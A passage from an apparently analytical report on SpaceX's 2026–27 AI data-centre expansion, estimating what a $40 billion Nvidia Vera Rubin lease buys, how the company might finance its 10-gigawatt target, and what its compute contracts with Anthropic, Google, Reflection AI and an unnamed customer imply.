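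SpaceX has done better against its more cautious targets. In its listing documents, it described about 540,000 current and planned GPUs at Colossus, according to The Decoder, and Colossus 2 alone had passed that number by late September. SpaceX has also probably met its August target of more than 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, since even the lower version of Johnsen's October forecast would have put it just short of 2 gigawatts with two months to go.

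It is therefore reasonable to allow for a delay of about six months in Musk's larger targets. If SpaceX took eighteen months instead of twelve to add 10 gigawatts, and built at an even pace, it would add about 6.7 gigawatts in 2027 and finish the year with a little over 9, which would still meet the August target. The delay could easily be longer, because SpaceX has never built nearly this fast and would have to open many sites at once, each with its own power supply and permits.

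For the leased chips, SpaceX's progress in the first half of 2027 matters more than its total in December. Apollo's lessor is due to begin deliveries early in the year, when SpaceX will probably be building more slowly than at the end. If the buildings are late, SpaceX will have to postpone deliveries or pay rent on GPUs it cannot yet switch on.

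## How much computing $40 billion buys

If SpaceX spent all $40 billion on Vera Rubin racks, it could buy roughly 320,000 to 480,000 GPUs, which would draw 1 to 1.5 gigawatts. The lease SpaceX signed in December allows for up to $51.3 billion of equipment, which would raise the range to 410,000 to 620,000 GPUs and 1.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. That is between a tenth and a fifth of the compute SpaceX wants to add in 2027. These estimates use analysts' prices because SpaceX hasn't published a chip count or what it pays for a rack.

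### Dividing by the cost of a gigawatt

The quickest way to estimate how much computing $40 billion buys is to divide it by the cost of a gigawatt of AI data centre. Published costs range from $22.5 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt.

Cape Fear Advisors used SpaceX's own figures to estimate a low and a high cost per gigawatt. The low estimate is $22.5 billion. To get it, the firm took the bottom of SpaceX's forecast for capital expenditure in the fourth quarter of 2026 ($35 billion), assumed AI's share would be the same as in the third quarter (about 84%), and divided by 1.3 gigawatts, the most SpaceX expected to add in the quarter. The high estimate is $34.5 billion, which is everything SpaceX had spent on AI by the end of September ($58.8 billion) divided by the 1.7 gigawatts then installed.

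The high figure overstates the cost because some of the $58.8 billion was spent on capacity still under construction. The low figure probably understates it by a larger amount. SpaceX doesn't pay for all of its equipment in the quarter it arrives, and its unpaid bills rose by $5.0 billion in the third quarter. Capital expenditure also excludes $3.9 billion of equipment that SpaceX obtained through other financing, including the Valor leases, in the first half of the year.

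Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the Memphis site had cost $35.8 billion by August, when it had 946 megawatts of IT power, and will have cost $58.0 billion by early 2027, when it will have 1,531 megawatts. Both work out to about $38 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity from satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures, so its figures are a useful check on Cape Fear's accounting. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, use a round $50 billion per gigawatt. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data and forecasts about AI chips and data centres.

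| Source of the cost | Cost per gigawatt | $40 billion buys | $51.3 billion buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Fear Advisors, low | $22.5 billion | 1.8 GW | 2.3 GW |
| Cape Fear Advisors, high | $34.5 billion | 1.2 GW | 1.5 GW |
| Epoch AI | about $38 billion | 1.1 GW | 1.4 GW |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | $50 billion | 0.8 GW | 1.0 GW |

The rows don't all measure power the same way. The Cape Fear row uses SpaceX's nameplate compute, while Epoch AI's IT power also includes equipment outside the GPU servers. Epoch AI estimates that the GPU servers account for about 830 of the 946 megawatts. Counting only those servers is closer to SpaceX's own measure and raises Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt to about $43 billion.

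A bigger problem is that these costs include buildings, cooling and power plants. The Apollo lease covers only "GPU pods and related equipment", according to secwatch.observer, so the money should equip more capacity than the table suggests. But the first three rows are based on data centres that SpaceX has filled mostly with Blackwell chips, and Vera Rubin racks are much more expensive.

### Counting racks instead

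According to 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, the research firm Bernstein puts the cost of a Vera Rubin data centre at $47.3 billion per gigawatt, up from about $40.5 billion for Blackwell. Racks make up $32.3 billion of the Vera Rubin total, or 68%. The other $15 billion pays for land, buildings, and electrical and mechanical equipment. Cape Fear's figures for Nscale, a neocloud, suggest a slightly higher equipment share of about three-quarters. At these shares, $40 billion of racks would go into data centres costing $53 billion to $59 billion altogether.

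Bernstein counts a gigawatt as the electricity for the whole site, and the racks use 78% of it. A gigawatt of SpaceX's nameplate compute would therefore cost about $61 billion at Bernstein's prices, more than any figure in the table above. SpaceX may well spend less, since it builds fast and supplies much of its own power.

Bernstein expects a Vera Rubin rack to cost about $9.1 million in 2027. Its 72 GPUs cost about $4 million, at $55,000 each, and memory and storage add $3.2 million. Most of the rest is networking, cooling and power equipment.

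Other analysts expect lower prices. Bank of America estimates the rack at $6 million to $7 million, compared with $3 million to $4 million for Blackwell (赵, *华尔街力挺英伟达*). MPAK (2026) gives a range of $6 million to $9 million in *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов*.

Much of the disagreement is about memory. Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* (2026) reports that Bernstein expects the price of the fast memory beside each GPU to rise from $16.60 a gigabyte in mid-2026 to about $53 in 2027. Bernstein thinks Nvidia will pass the whole increase on to its customers. Nvidia may also put less memory in each rack, which the broker GF Securities thinks could cut the related costs by nearly half, according to TechNews' *記憶體太貴了！輝達正降低 Vera Rubin NV72 機櫃平台記憶體容量減少成本* (2026). If that halved Bernstein's entire estimate for memory and storage,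 the rack would cost about $7.5 million.

SpaceX might also get a bulk discount, but there is little sign of one so far. Basenor's *SpaceX Orders $52B in Nvidia GB300 GPUs* describes a reported order for about 13,000 GB300 racks, which Musk acknowledged in July. That is about $4 million a rack, the top of Bank of America's range for Blackwell.

The table below uses three prices for a Vera Rubin rack and Bernstein's figure of 220 kilowatts for its power.

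| Price per rack | Racks for $40 billion | GPUs | Compute | Racks for $51.3 billion | GPUs | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million | 6,700 | 480,000 | 1.5 GW | 8,600 | 620,000 | 1.9 GW |
| $7.5 million | 5,300 | 380,000 | 1.2 GW | 6,800 | 490,000 | 1.5 GW |
| $9.1 million | 4,400 | 320,000 | 1.0 GW | 5,600 | 410,000 | 1.2 GW |

The top row probably overstates how much computing the money buys. Bernstein's price includes storage and some of the switches that connect racks. If the cheaper estimates leave these out, SpaceX would have to buy them separately, and the lease could well cover them as "related equipment". Running the racks at 190 kilowatts instead of 220 would cut the power by about 14% but leave the number of GPUs unchanged. A middle estimate for the full lease is therefore a little under 500,000 GPUs and 1.5 gigawatts.

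Vera Rubin racks alone cost $27 billion to $41 billion per gigawatt, about as much as SpaceX has been paying for a gigawatt of Blackwell with the building included. The two corrections therefore roughly cancel out, and $40 billion buys about 1 to 1.5 gigawatts, within the 0.8 to 1.8 gigawatts from the simple division.

SpaceX gets more computing for the higher price. Bernstein says a Vera Rubin rack has 3.5 times the output of a Blackwell rack in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind that AI models use heavily. By that measure, $40 billion of Vera Rubin racks would do two to three times as much arithmetic as all 550,000 Blackwell GPUs that Colossus 2 was running in late September.

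Nvidia advertises a larger gain. It says Vera Rubin produces about ten times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) per megawatt as the current Grace Blackwell rack, according to *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026). Arithmetic per watt only roughly doubles on Bernstein's figures, so the rest of the tenfold gain probably comes from faster memory, software and a favourable choice of workload. Customers may therefore see a smaller gain.

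### One instalment of the 2027 plan

Cape Fear Advisors estimates that the 10 to 10.5 gigawatts SpaceX would have to add in 2027 would cost $225 billion to $362 billion. Musk's $40 billion is 11 to 18% of that, and the full $51.3 billion is 14 to 23%. The full lease would supply about 1.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, or 12 to 19% of 10 gigawatts.

Even $225 billion, the top of Cape Fear's range, may be too low. At 220 kilowatts each, 10 gigawatts of Vera Rubin would take about 45,000 racks, which would cost $270 billion to $410 billion, excluding buildings. Using GB300s at $4 million a rack would still cost about $300 billion. The $225 billion figure is more plausible as the cash SpaceX itself would spend during 2027, with lessors and suppliers initially paying for much of the equipment. At SemiAnalysis's $50 billion per gigawatt, 10 gigawatts would cost $500 billion, and $40 billion would cover 8%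 of that.

The lease would account for a larger share of new capacity in the months when the chips are due. If SpaceX built at an even pace, it would add 5 gigawatts in the first half of 2027, and the full lease would supply between a quarter and two-fifths of that. The share would be higher if SpaceX starts the year slowly. The lease alone could supply about as many GPUs as the 440,000-unit Grok cluster due by the end of June, but so could any other order of this size, so the match is little evidence of where the leased chips will go.

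The buildings and power for the leased equipment would cost SpaceX another $24 billion to $36 billion, based on Bernstein's figure of $15 billion per gigawatt of site power.

In *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing*, Udinmwen (2026) calls the $44 billion note sale behind the lease a record. SpaceX would need several more sales of that size to pay for 2027.

### Where the rest of the money might come from

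SpaceX raised $85.7 billion in its listing. After capital expenditure of $19.6 billion in the third quarter and the amount it forecast for the fourth, it would have $26 billion to $31 billion of that left at the end of the year. Adding the $43.6 billion financed through the lease makes $70 billion to $75 billion, about a third of Cape Fear's lowest cost for 2027. This excludes SpaceX's other cash and its businesses' earnings, but those would have to be very large to close the gap.

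#### Nvidia's possible role

In August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected Nvidia to help through vendor financing, in which a supplier lends to its customer or lets it pay later. They thought this was probably why Musk had committed to Nvidia, since xAI and SpaceX had seriously considered chips from Google and AMD. Musk gave technical reasons, and both explanations could be true.

Within days of their article, Nvidia announced a roughly similar plan, though the money would come from others. Davison (2026) reports in *Nvidia and partners aim to unlock $500bn in AI infrastructure spending* that Nvidia would set up financing platforms with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Campbell, in *Filling In the Gaps in Nvidia’s $500 Billion Financing Pitch*, took the plan as a sign that Nvidia was moving away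 from acting as a financier itself.

Four of those six firms are behind the SpaceX lease: Apollo, Goldman Sachs, BlackRock and KKR. The lease may therefore be one of the first deals under Nvidia's plan, but SpaceX's filings don't establish whether it is, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) notes in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*. The overlap is weak evidence, because these firms are some of the largest lenders and would probably appear in a deal this big anyway.

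It is also unclear whether Nvidia carries any of the risk. For a $3.1 billion loan to ZanKore, a company in Indonesia, Nvidia proposed a contract to cover computing capacity that ZanKore fails to sell, but the two had not settled the terms. No report describes such a promise for SpaceX, and Cape Fear Advisors attributes the lease's 8.28% interest rate to SpaceX's own credit. That rate is lower than the 9 to 15% that the neocloud CoreWeave pays on GPU loans it guarantees itself, but higher than the 7% it pays on a GPU loan secured by a contract with Meta. A guarantee from Nvidia would presumably have lowered SpaceX's rate.

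Vendor financing would let SpaceX install chips before paying for them, but the company would still owe the money and need revenue to repay it.

#### Whether rents could repay the chips within a year

SemiAnalysis expects this revenue to come from very high rents. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think SpaceX can charge $30 billion to $50 billion a year per gigawatt because only it can deliver large clusters in three to five months. They argue that these rents would recover the capital cost in less than a year and raise SpaceX's annualized revenue to $300 billion by the end of 2027.

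Their own numbers don't quite support the first part. Rent of $30 billion to $50 billion a year would take 12 to 20 months to repay a building cost of $50 billion per gigawatt, even if customers rented everything from the first day and electricity were free. Payback in under a year requires both a high rent and a lower building cost. At Cape Fear's $34.5 billion per gigawatt and the top rent, for example, it would take about eight months.

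They also assume that SpaceX rents out only half of what it adds in 2027 and keeps the rest to train models for Grok and Cursor. Revenue from the rented half would have to cover the cost of both halves, which doubles the payback time to between two and slightly more than three years. To reach $300 billion, SpaceX would need to charge the top price on the rented half and earn another $50 billion to $100 billion from its older capacity. Microsoft alone might account for half the total, since they consider it realistic that the company will rent 3 gigawatts at $50 billion per gigawatt per year.

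Most of the rent would also arrive too late to pay for the 2027 construction. If SpaceX added 10 gigawatts evenly over the year and rented out half of it as it was built, an average of 2.5 gigawatts would be earning rent. That would bring in $75 billion to $125 billion in 2027, while the construction would cost $500 billion at SemiAnalysis's price.

The rent is the most doubtful assumption. In the same article, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues use $3 per GPU-hour, or about $12 billion a year per gigawatt, as a conservative market price for GB300s, and they estimate that OpenAI pays Microsoft about $14 billion. They argue for a much higher price because OpenAI and Anthropic could each earn over $100 billion a year from a gigawatt by selling access to their models. But that only shows what these customers could afford. If they can get computing elsewhere for $14 billion, they will pay SpaceX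 more only while they need it sooner than other suppliers can provide it.

The bottom of the range, a rent of $30 billion per gigawatt, is less extreme than it looks because it would apply to Vera Rubin. It works out to about $10.50 an hour for each Vera Rubin GPU, which is 3.5 times the $3 price of a GB300, but the Vera Rubin GPU also does about 3.5 times as much arithmetic. SpaceX could therefore charge that rent if customers kept paying the same price per calculation, but they usually expect that price to fall with a new generation of chips.

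There is already some evidence of pressure on prices. On 4 December, Shaw's *Elon Musk Spacex Google Computing Deal* (2026) reported price cuts and worries about a glut of chips in connection with SpaceX's 90-day rentals. PitchBook's *Q2 2026 SpaceX Update* (2026) put SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google at about $26 billion a year, rising towards $60 billion if fully rented out. The $300 billion forecast is five times the higher figure.

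SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this subject. It sells its data centre and energy models to the industry, and Knuhtsen and colleagues advertise a SpaceX funding model in their November article. Much of the detail behind the forecasts can't be checked without buying it. But the firm seems to have good sources among suppliers. By its own account, it told customers on 23 June that an order for 5 to 10 gigawatts was circulating in the supply chain, six weeks before Musk announced his target. That is a good reason to trust it on how much SpaceX is ordering, but less so on what customers will pay.

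#### Cape Fear's count of the missing cash

Cape Fear Advisors has kept a running total of what SpaceX has said it will build and compares it with the cash SpaceX holds. The total rose from $235 billion in May to $430 billion at the end of August. In October, the only item Cape Fear could cross off was the purchase of Cursor. SpaceX had paid for Cursor in shares, so Cape Fear could not tell from the deal where the cash for the rest would come from. Cape Fear stresses that SpaceX has to spend the money and then finish the capacity before it can earn revenue.

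The point about timing is sound, and timing is the main weakness in SemiAnalysis's forecast. But comparing plans with cash in hand is a harsh test, because few companies hold the full cost of a large expansion before they begin. Cape Fear's October count shows that SpaceX had not yet found most of the money, which doesn't mean lenders will refuse to provide it. SpaceX signed the Apollo lease about six weeks after Cape Fear published the count, and lenders have just put up more than SpaceX first asked for.

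#### What the lease itself needs to earn

The leased chips are much easier to pay for than the whole plan. Cape Fear puts SpaceX's current revenue at about $15 billion a year per gigawatt. At that price, renting out all the leased equipment would bring in $19 billion to $28 billion a year. SpaceX owes about $12.5 billion in rent in the first full year, which it could cover by renting out 45% to 67% of the equipment, or 22% to 34% if it could charge $30 billion per gigawatt. Electricity for all the equipment would cost another $2 billion to $3 billion a year at Bernstein's rate.

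SpaceX could therefore keep a third or more of these chips for Grok and still pay Apollo. If it needs rental income from the chips to help pay for the rest of the 13 gigawatts, it will have to rent out more of them.

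## What the customer contracts show about who uses the computing

From December 2026, SpaceX's four known computing customers are due to pay it $3.43 billion a month, or about $41 billion a year. They are Anthropic, Google, a start-up called Reflection AI and a company that SpaceX did not name when it announced the deal. None of the published terms mentions Vera Rubin or a start in 2027, and the chips SpaceX planned to install by the end of 2026 are enough to serve all four customers. The contracts therefore don't show who will use the leased chips. SpaceX will probably rent out many of them, because it has repeatedly found large customers at short notice. But most of the four customers can leave on 90 days' notice, while SpaceX has to pay Apollo's lessor for about five years.

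### The four contracts

| | Anthropic | Google | Reflection AI | Unnamed customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $920 million | $150 million | $1.11 billion |
| Nvidia GPUs | about 325,000 | about 110,000 | GB300s, number not given | not given |
| Site | Colossus 1 and 2 | Colossus 1 or 2 | Colossus 2 | not given |
| Full fee from | July 2026 | October 2026 | July 2026 | December 2026 |
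| Runs until | May 2029 | June 2029 | end of 2029 | possibly mid-2027 |
| Right to cancel | 90 days' notice | 90 days' notice, after 31 December 2026 | 90 days' notice, after the first three months | some exit options |

#### Anthropic

SpaceX disclosed the Anthropic terms in a passage of its listing prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic paid a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity online. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that the contract is worth nearly $45 billion in total and is part of an expanded deal to support Claude.

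The expansion probably explains why sources disagree about the number of GPUs. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*, gives 325,000. Basenor's *SpaceX Lands $13.3B/Year AI Compute Deal Starting December 2026* gives just over 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts, which is about the size of Colossus 1. The lower count most likely covers only that site, and the higher one adds about 105,000 GPUs at Colossus 2.

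At the full fee, Anthropic would have paid $3.75 billion in the third quarter, about half of the AI revenue that Gerut reported. Google was not yet paying its full fee in the second quarter, so Anthropic is probably also the large buyer that SpaceX did not name in its filing for that quarter, as The Next Web noted.

#### Google

Google signed its cloud agreement with SpaceX on 5 June. The fee covers CPUs, memory and other components as well as the GPUs, according to the filing quoted in Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026). The payments come to about $30 billion over 33 months, the total given in Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Johnsen says in SpaceX's transcript of the August call that the cloud agreements signed in the second quarter gave customers access to Colossus 1 and 2, so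 the chips Google is renting should be at one or both.

SpaceX had to deliver all the GPUs by 30 September. If it hadn't done so by the end of a one-month grace period, Google could cancel the contract or keep the GPUs it had received for a lower fee, according to Verdict. SpaceX probably had enough chips to meet the deadline, since Colossus 2 was running 550,000 GPUs by late September.

A Google spokesperson called the company's contract with SpaceX "bridge capacity" to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for AI agents, according to AFP's *SpaceX signs pre-IPO deal to provide AI computing to Google* (2026). Google is therefore using the chips mainly to run finished models for customers, and only until it has enough capacity of its own.

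#### Reflection AI

Reflection AI is a young open-source AI company. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) puts its contract at $6.3 billion in total and reports that Nvidia invested around $800 million in the company in 2025. That investment would cover about five months of Reflection's payments to SpaceX, which spends heavily on Nvidia's chips. Demand that a chip supplier helps fund is a poor guide to what customers would pay on their own, but this is a small problem here because Reflection accounts for only 4% of the monthly total.

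#### The unnamed customer

Johnsen announced the fourth contract at a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September and said SpaceX had closed it earlier that month, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026). ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI заполучила загадочного заказчика, который будет приносить ей $13,3 млрд в год* (2026) describes the customer as an AI business that was still unnamed a few days later.

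Some people have guessed OpenAI because it already had a relationship with Cursor, but that is weak evidence. Microsoft is at least as plausible, since it was negotiating with SpaceX over the summer.

The length of this contract is also uncertain. The News International reports that SpaceX's contracts last about six months and have exit options. This is wrong for the three earlier contracts, but it may be true of the new one, which would then end around the end of May 2027.

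SpaceX may have a fifth contract. In August, Johnsen said that the company had signed another $6.7 billion of cloud business in July, spread over six months and building up from October. That averages $1.12 billion a month, almost exactly the unnamed customer's fee, so he may have been describing an earlier version of the same deal. However, he later said that the unnamed customer's deal closed in September and starts in December, which suggests that the two are separate. On the other hand, ServerNews reports that he put the total from all hosting at $41.1 billion a year, and the four contracts account for all of that. If the July business is separate, customers will be paying SpaceX about $4.5 billion a month in the winter of 2026–27.

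### Why Google pays twice as much per GPU as Anthropic

Anthropic pays about $5.30 an hour for each GPU and Google about $11.50, assuming 730 hours in a month.

Most of the gap probably comes from the age of the chips. Colossus 1 has roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s, the generation before Blackwell, and only about 30,000 GB200s, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. If Anthropic rents 220,000 GPUs there, about two-thirds of its chips are at the older site and almost none are left for Google. Google must then be getting mostly Blackwells at Colossus 2.

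If Anthropic pays the same price per GPU as Google for its roughly 105,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, those would cost it about $880 million a month. The remaining $370 million would be about $2.30 an hour for each GPU at Colossus 1. That is a believable price for an H100, since SemiAnalysis uses $3 as a conservative price for the much newer GB300. The age of the chips could therefore explain the whole gap.

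Anthropic may also have got a better deal because it signed first, when SpaceX had idle capacity. Google signed a few weeks later, facing more demand than it had expected. Johnsen said in August that the economics were "increasingly favorable" with each agreement.

Google pays nearly four times SemiAnalysis's market price for a GB300, and none of this explains why. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues attribute the price to what they call value-based pricing. Most companies that rent out GPUs add a margin to their costs, they say, but Musk charges according to what an AI developer can earn from the chips. Sean Cray, an analyst at the rating agency Moody's, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that SpaceX can charge a premium to customers who need computing immediately. Google presumably also pays extra for the right to cancel.

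If Google's GPUs are GB300s, they draw about 0.2 gigawatts, and Google is paying roughly $54 billion a year per gigawatt, a little above the $30 billion to $50 billion that SemiAnalysis expects SpaceX to charge in 2027. So at least one large customer has already agreed to a price that seems very high as a forecast of what customers in general will pay. But Google needed only 110,000 GPUs, and SpaceX would have to install about three million in 2027 to meet its target. It will probably have to charge less to rent out a large share of those.

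### Whether any contract needs chips that arrive in 2027

SpaceX should have about 1.4 million GPUs installed by the end of 2026 if it keeps to Musk's schedule, with 1.2 million at Colossus 2 and the rest at Colossus 1. Anthropic and Google use 435,000 of them. Reflection and the unnamed customer would together need about 150,000 if they pay what Google pays per GPU, or about 330,000 if they pay what Anthropic pays.

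The four contracts therefore take up roughly 590,000 to 760,000 GPUs, or 40 to 55% of the total. The remaining GPUs would be enough for the July business even if it is a separate contract. If its last GB300s were months late, SpaceX could still serve every customer without using the leased chips.

The leased chips also cannot be the ones that first serve the four customers, because all four are due to be paying by December 2026 and deliveries under the Apollo lease begin in 2027.

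SpaceX usually signs contracts shortly before they start, so it may have customers in mind for the new chips even if they haven't signed. Reflection's deal became public about a week before its payments began. Google signed in June for full capacity in October, the business signed in July starts in October, and the unnamed customer signed in September for December. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say SpaceX sells capacity three to five months ahead. At that pace, a customer for chips arriving in April would sign between November and January. By early December 2026, only the earliest deliveries would normally have had a customer.

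On the August call, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company was adding capacity for Grok and for "other leading companies such as Google and Anthropic". But she was talking about SpaceX's computing as a whole and did not promise either company any particular chips.

Existing customers could also move to the new chips. The contracts run into 2029, but Google, for example, could give 90 days' notice, give up its Blackwells and sign a new contract for Vera Rubin chips. SpaceX would then easily find a customer for the leased Vera Rubin chips but would have to find another for the Blackwells.

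The unnamed customer is in the best position to do this if its contract really is for six months, because the contract would come up for renewal just as SpaceX was taking delivery of Vera Rubin racks.

### Microsoft, Google and the Pentagon

Microsoft is the most likely of the possible new customers to take a large share of the leased chips. The Information reported that Microsoft held talks over the summer about renting computing from SpaceX, but did not report an agreement.

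Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast a very large contract, with Microsoft taking 3 gigawatts. They estimate that the $250 billion of computing Microsoft agreed to supply to OpenAI in October 2025 amounts to about 7 gigawatts. This commitment left Microsoft short of capacity for its own products, such as Copilot and the service through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft has since contracted for more than 10 gigawatts elsewhere, but this capacity arrives in late 2027 and 2028.

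Microsoft's shortage should therefore be worst at about the time the leased chips arrive. A 3-gigawatt contract could use all of them and more.

SemiAnalysis also argues that a contract with 90-day notice would be easy for Microsoft's finance chief to approve, because it puts no long-term obligation on the balance sheet. That gives good reason to expect Microsoft to sign a contract, but much less reason to expect it to keep paying $50 billion a year per gigawatt once its own capacity is ready.

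Musk reportedly said in November that Google wants more computing as well. He is describing a customer's interest as the seller, which is much weaker evidence than a contract. His claim is plausible, because Google's demand had already exceeded its plans in June. But if Google still sees SpaceX as a temporary supplier, it may want extra chips for only a year or so.

The Pentagon is another possible customer, but a less certain one. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, The Wall Street Journal reported in July that talks were under way on a deal for data centre capacity to run AI models, which could be worth billions of dollars. The deal was not final, and in September ServerNews still described the talks as rumoured. The reports give no site, start date or type of chip.

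Most of this demand is for running finished models. Google wants to serve Gemini Enterprise, Microsoft would mainly serve OpenAI's models, and the Pentagon talks were also about running models. If customers like these take the leased chips, SpaceX can spread the chips over several sites.

### What 90 days' notice means for five-year debt

The cancellation rights make the contracts worth much less to a lender than their headline values. Anthropic, Google and Reflection agreed to pay about $80 billion in total if they keep their contracts for the full term. But the cloud agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter included only $14.1 billion in contracted sales, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

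The cancellation rights probably explain the difference. If all three customers had given notice as early as they could, they would have owed about $10 billion from July on, plus Google's reduced fees before October. Adding the $1.6 billion SpaceX had already earned by the end of June brings the total close to $14.1 billion. SpaceX could therefore count on only about a sixth of the headline value.

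SpaceX has no such option to end the Apollo lease early. A customer renting the leased chips on SpaceX's usual terms would be committed for only one of the lease's about twenty quarters.

The timing of cancellations could make this worse. Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that customers might leave if they found cheaper computing. SpaceX would then have to find new customers while prices were falling everywhere, and its chips would be worth less if it tried to sell them.

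SpaceX has a lot of room to cut its prices, however. If it rented out every leased GPU for the whole first year, it could cover Apollo's rent and the electricity by charging only about $3 to $4 an hour per GPU. Google pays $11.50 an hour for a chip that is probably a generation older. Idle GPUs are a bigger danger than lower prices, because the break-even price doubles if half of them go unrented.

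SpaceX responds to these worries by saying that demand exceeds supply. On the August call, JP Morgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked whether the company could keep charging premium prices. Musk pointed to the memory shortage and said that prices should rise. He also expected old chips to stay useful because smaller models keep getting better, and suggested that an H100 might eventually run an AI comparable to a human engineer.

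But better small models don't necessarily raise rents. If an H100 can do work that used to need several newer chips, customers need less hardware for the same work. Rents would hold up only if customers found enough new work to make up the difference. So far they have, and they may well continue to through 2027, but SpaceX needs that to last into 2031 or 2032 to cover the whole lease.

Johnsen relied more on the speed of payback, telling analysts that SpaceX was earning back the cost of new computing capacity in less than a year. Google's contract supports this, at least before running costs. At Epoch AI's figure of about $38 billion per gigawatt, the capacity for 110,000 GB300s would cost $7.7 billion, which Google's full fee would repay in a little over eight months.

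Google can leave slightly sooner. If it gives notice at the start of January, the contract ends around 1 April 2027, after six months at the full fee. By then it would have paid $5.5 billion, or about 70% of the cost, plus whatever it paid before October. To recover the rest, SpaceX would need only a few more months of rent from another customer. The 90-day notice is therefore a tolerable risk at Google's price, but a serious one near the $3 market price, where payback takes almost three years.

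There are already signs that customers have alternatives. In July, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Meta was in talks to rent computing to Anthropic for up to $10 billion over two years. Per month, that would be about a third of what Anthropic pays SpaceX. Reports of price cuts followed in early December. Neither development shows that demand has fallen below supply, and Anthropic may want to rent from both companies. But SpaceX plans to add far more capacity in 2027 than it has now, and other suppliers are expanding too.

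SpaceX can also cancel the contracts, so they are an uncertain guide to who will use the chips, even after a customer has started using them. If SpaceX needed more computing for Grok, it could give notice and take the chips back about three months later.

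## What is meant for Grok, Cursor and Musk's other companies

SpaceX has given only one figure for how it will divide its computing. In August 2026 Musk said training Grok might take about 10%, leaving the rest for inference and customers. In October he announced a Grok training cluster almost as large as everything the Apollo lease is likely to supply. The two plans are compatible if SpaceX gets close to 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027, so the cluster doesn't mean SpaceX has given up on renting computing to customers. The coding tool Cursor will also use some of the computing, but there is much less evidence that Tesla or Starlink will.

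### The 10% figure

On the August call, UBS analyst John Hodulik asked how much of the 2027 capacity SpaceX would have to reserve for training Grok. Musk replied that training's share would fall over time and that "far more of the compute" would go to inference or to customers, according to SpaceX's transcript. He then suggested "maybe 10%" for Grok training, but this was a rough guess, as he had just said that anyone building a financial model has to "plug in some number".

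Musk's other 90% includes running Grok for SpaceX's own users, and he didn't say how much capacity that would need. New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* therefore overstates his answer when it summarises it as "reserving most future capacity for external customers", though the body of the article reports it correctly.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues assume a much larger share for training. They assign half of the capacity SpaceX adds in 2027 to the Grok and Cursor teams. If SpaceX adds 10 gigawatts, that would be 5 gigawatts, about four times Musk's 10% of a 13-gigawatt total. But they chose the figure for a revenue forecast, so it isn't evidence of what SpaceX has decided. They probably meant it to be cautious, because they also count no revenue from running Grok.

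The table below applies these splits to the middle estimate for the full lease, about 490,000 Vera Rubin GPUs and 1.5 gigawatts. The last row shows what would happen if SpaceX filled the whole Grok cluster from the lease.

| Split | In-house training | Left for other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's 10% | 49,000 GPUs, 0.15 GW | 441,000 GPUs for customers and Grok inference |
| SemiAnalysis's half | 245,000 GPUs, 0.75 GW | 245,000 GPUs for customers |
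| Grok cluster filled first | 440,000 GPUs, 1.3 GW | 50,000 GPUs for customers and Grok inference |

The number of chips SpaceX keeps for Grok greatly affects how much of Apollo's rent it can pay by renting out the others. At SpaceX's current revenue of about $15 billion a year per gigawatt, renting out half the chips would bring in about $11 billion, a little less than the $12.5 billion it owes Apollo for the first full year. If the Grok cluster took 440,000 chips, the remaining 50,000 would earn only about $2 billion, and SpaceX would have to pay the rest from its other businesses.

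However, SpaceX could put all the leased chips in the Grok cluster and still keep training near 10% of its total by renting out chips from other orders. At 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts, the cluster would be 9 to 11% of the 13-gigawatt total, about the share Musk gave in August.

The share would be higher in the middle of 2027. If SpaceX built at an even pace, it would have about 8 gigawatts by the end of June, when the cluster is due, and the cluster would make up 15 to 18% of that. The cluster would also make up about a quarter of the capacity SpaceX added in the first half of the year. If nothing is known about which order goes where, a leased chip has at least a one in four chance of ending up in the Grok cluster. The chance is probably higher, because some of the other chips arriving in those months will be GB300s, which Musk hasn't included in the cluster.

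#### How much SpaceX keeps for itself now

SpaceX currently keeps far more than 10% of its GPUs for its own use, counting both training and inference. Customers would use 40 to 55% of the roughly 1.4 million GPUs SpaceX expects to have at the end of 2026, under the contracts disclosed by September.

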